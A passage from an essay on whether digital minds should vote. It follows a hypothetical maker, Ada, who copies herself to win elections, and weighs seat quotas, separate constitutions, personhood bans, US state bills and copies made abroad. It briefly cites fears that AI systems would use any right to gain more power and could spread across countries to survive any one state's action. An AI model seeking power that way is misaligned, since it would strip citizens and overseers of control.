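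The Lebanese system also has a loophole. Voters of every religion in a district help choose all its members, so in a mostly Muslim district, Muslims can decide which Christian wins a Christian seat. If digital minds could vote for the human seats, Ada could fill those seats with humans loyal to her party. To close this loophole, a digital version would need separate electoral rolls for humans and digital minds.

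Even then, Ada could use her copies to win the digital seats. If there were only 500 other digital voters, her 999 copies would control them all. How much this mattered would depend on the size of the digital share. Let *d* be that share, and let *s* be the share of human voters who support Ada's party. If seats match votes, her party wins a majority when

*d* + (1 − *d*)*s* > 1/2

With 40% of the human vote, the party needs *d* to be more than one-sixth for a majority. If digital minds held 10% of the seats, taking them all would give it only 46% of parliament. If they held 20%, it would have 52%. Even a quite small digital share could therefore let a maker decide who governed. Combining fixed shares with the shared-vote rule would make it harder for Ada to take the digital seats, but most of that protection would come from the shared-vote rule.

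### Separate constitutions

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise, but do not propose, the more radical possibility that humans and artificial persons might live under separate constitutional orders, each with its own principles of justice. Relations between the two groups would follow something like the "law of peoples", John Rawls's account of fair relations between societies. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether a human could choose to live under the constitution for artificial persons, or an artificial person under the human one.

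Ada's copies would then vote in a digital parliament, and she would keep her single vote in the human parliament. Nothing the copies did would change the number of votes in human elections. The digital parliament could decide for itself how to count minds that split and merge.

But the two groups would still share a planet. They would both need electricity, for example, and would have to agree on where to build data centres and who paid for defence. If a joint council decided these matters, it would need a rule for dividing its votes, and the argument over fixed shares would start again. If they negotiated as separate countries, the outcome might depend on which side needed the other more. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that artificial persons would necessarily need human cooperation.

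Separation has also served as an excuse to exclude people. South Africa's apartheid governments assigned Black citizens to supposedly self-governing "homelands" and used this to justify denying them a vote in the country where most of them worked. Digital minds that did most of a country's work could similarly object to being denied a vote there. Schwitzgebel mentions a less coercive version, in which people create digital minds only in separate societies where the minds are free and equal with any humans who volunteer to join. Humans who joined would at least know what they were agreeing to.

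It is also unclear which constitutional order an upload would belong to. If Ada's husband were human and her body died, she might have to leave his constitutional order for one she had never wanted to live under.

### Refusing personhood altogether

The simplest way to stop Ada is to deny legal personhood to all digital minds. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues for this in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She thinks nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and she does not think corporations are people either. If the law gave responsibility to something that companies could manufacture and copy quickly, she writes, it would become "just a vector of power for capital".

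In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that today's AI systems are probably not conscious and that, even if they were, they would lack the kind of consciousness personhood requires, which is that of a single subject of experience that lasts over time. They also fear that AI systems would use almost any right to gain more. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, an introduction to the paper, Hoel (2026) warns that because AI systems are easy to clone, their votes would rapidly outweigh those of humans.

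A ban on AI voting might leave other routes to power. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself. American companies can spend money to influence elections, so Ada could have a thousand such companies pay for advertisements even if none of them could vote. Hoel and Aguirre want humans to control all AI systems and developers to build systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

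*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, opposes legal personhood for AI systems and adds that they "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The coalition that published it includes faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners, according to Hardin (2026), who announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI.

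Supporters of refusal also want to keep companies responsible for their products. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who had spent months talking to a chatbot. Its maker, Character.AI, asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that users had a right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. The judge did not accept this argument. The paper concludes that humans must answer for the machines they build.

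### Where the state bills stand

American states have begun to pass laws denying legal personhood to AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted theirs by September 2026. Early bills mostly targeted legal rights for rivers and animals, with AI as an afterthought, but recent ones focus on AI.

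Many of these bills go well beyond voting. Ohio's H.B. 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's page for the bill, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Missouri's *HB 1746* would similarly declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law (Missouri House of Representatives).

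Support crosses party lines. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, though it was not among the four laws in force by September. That month, Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat in Kentucky, announced a bill to confirm that AI can't be a person or shield anyone from criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). In November, Hoel and Aguirre still counted "at least four" states with a ban.

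The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of the bills or laws expires or requires legislators to consider new science. In a survey it cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25% to 30% for the chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. The article suggests that a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a finding by a scientific body could trigger a review. An animal-rights organisation has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

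AI Frontiers proposes banning only AI voting to address the danger of mass-produced voters. Ada would still have just one vote, and courts could still decide whether an AI system can own property or must pay for harm it caused. The broader bans seem to give up a lot of flexibility for very little extra protection, since the worry is about votes. A narrow ban could also exempt uploads of existing citizens, who have a better claim to a vote than newly designed minds.

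### What if the refused are really persons?

Denying in law that a mind is a person doesn't make it true. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that if artificial persons ever exist, people will have no choice about owing them respect, but they can choose whether to bring such persons into existence. On this view, the two parts of the declaration's clause on personhood depend on each other. Refusing personhood wrongs nobody as long as developers never build a mind that deserves it, but if one of them does, by accident or for profit, the refusal leaves that mind without protection against the people who broke the rule.

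Denying digital minds the vote does less damage than denying them all rights. Ada's copies would suffer far more from a law that let her delete them than from one that stopped them from voting. But without any votes, they would have to rely on human voters to prevent laws allowing their deletion.

### Equal status and unequal power

Bostrom and Shulman's principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination holds that a being's origin does not affect its moral status. Under this principle, torturing Ada's copy would be just as wrong as torturing a human with the same mind.

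They deny that equal status always requires equal treatment. A hospital with one dose of a drug might give it to the younger of two patients, who has more years to gain, without thinking the older one matters less. Parents may put their own child first while accepting that other children are equally important. Similarly, a state might have an overriding practical reason to treat Ada's copies differently from people born in the ordinary way.

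The reason for making copies share a vote is strongest if Ada broke the law. Suppose she made her 999 copies in secret after her country had banned mass copying. If each copy gets a full vote, her crime succeeds and other people will commit it too, so the copies should share her vote instead. They would keep their claim to safety, freedom and computing power, and lose only the extra political power that Ada wanted to gain through them.

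Critics can reply that this punishes innocent people to deter someone else. Laws once denied benefits to children born outside marriage, partly to deter their parents. In *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down one such law, saying it was unjust to penalise a child for the parents' conduct.

A child who received the benefits took no power from anybody else, and few couples would have had a child to collect them. But when 999 copies get the vote, everybody else's vote counts for less, and Ada gets what she broke the law for. This difference supports limiting the copies' votes, but not cutting off their electricity or letting Ada own them. The state should also punish Ada, since a fine or a prison sentence falls on the person responsible.

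The limit would deter makers only if they believed it would last. After thirty years, the public might feel sorry for the copies and give them full votes, which would greatly benefit Ada's party. A patient maker could count on this from the beginning, just as a government could wait for pressure to open New Caledonia's frozen roll.

### Voters made in another country

Ada could make her copies in a country that doesn't limit copying and send them home over the internet. Bostrom and Shulman note that an organisation of identically motivated minds could spread across many countries and survive action by any one of them. A rule that depends on controlling every computer would therefore be easier to evade than one that depends on controlling the electoral roll.

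Permits, quotas and bonds work poorly against digital minds brought in from abroad unless the country treats each arrival as a new creation, charging the same bond or using up the same permit. Qualifying periods still work, because the wait can start on arrival, but they only delay the votes. Fixed shares work better, since foreign copies can increase the number of digital voters but not the number of digital seats. Denying digital minds the vote also works, as long as the rule covers all of them, wherever they came from.

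The shared-vote rule still works if officials can find out whose copies the newcomers are. But a foreign government might, for a fee, certify Ada's 999 copies as 999 unrelated people. The home country could require applicants to prove their origins and give no separate vote to those who couldn't. That would deny a separate vote to some honest refugees whose records a hostile government had destroyed, though they could still receive other rights while officials looked for evidence.

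Countries that recognise each other's citizens would have a harder time removing the incentive. A citizen of one European Union country who lives in another can vote there in local and European elections. If one member gave citizenship to millions of copies, they could move to computers in other member countries and claim those votes. The Union's highest court ruled in April 2025 that Malta could not sell citizenship to investors, so members are not completely free to create citizens, but the court has never considered citizens who can copy themselves. The members would need a common rule for counting copies before any of them gave digital minds the vote.
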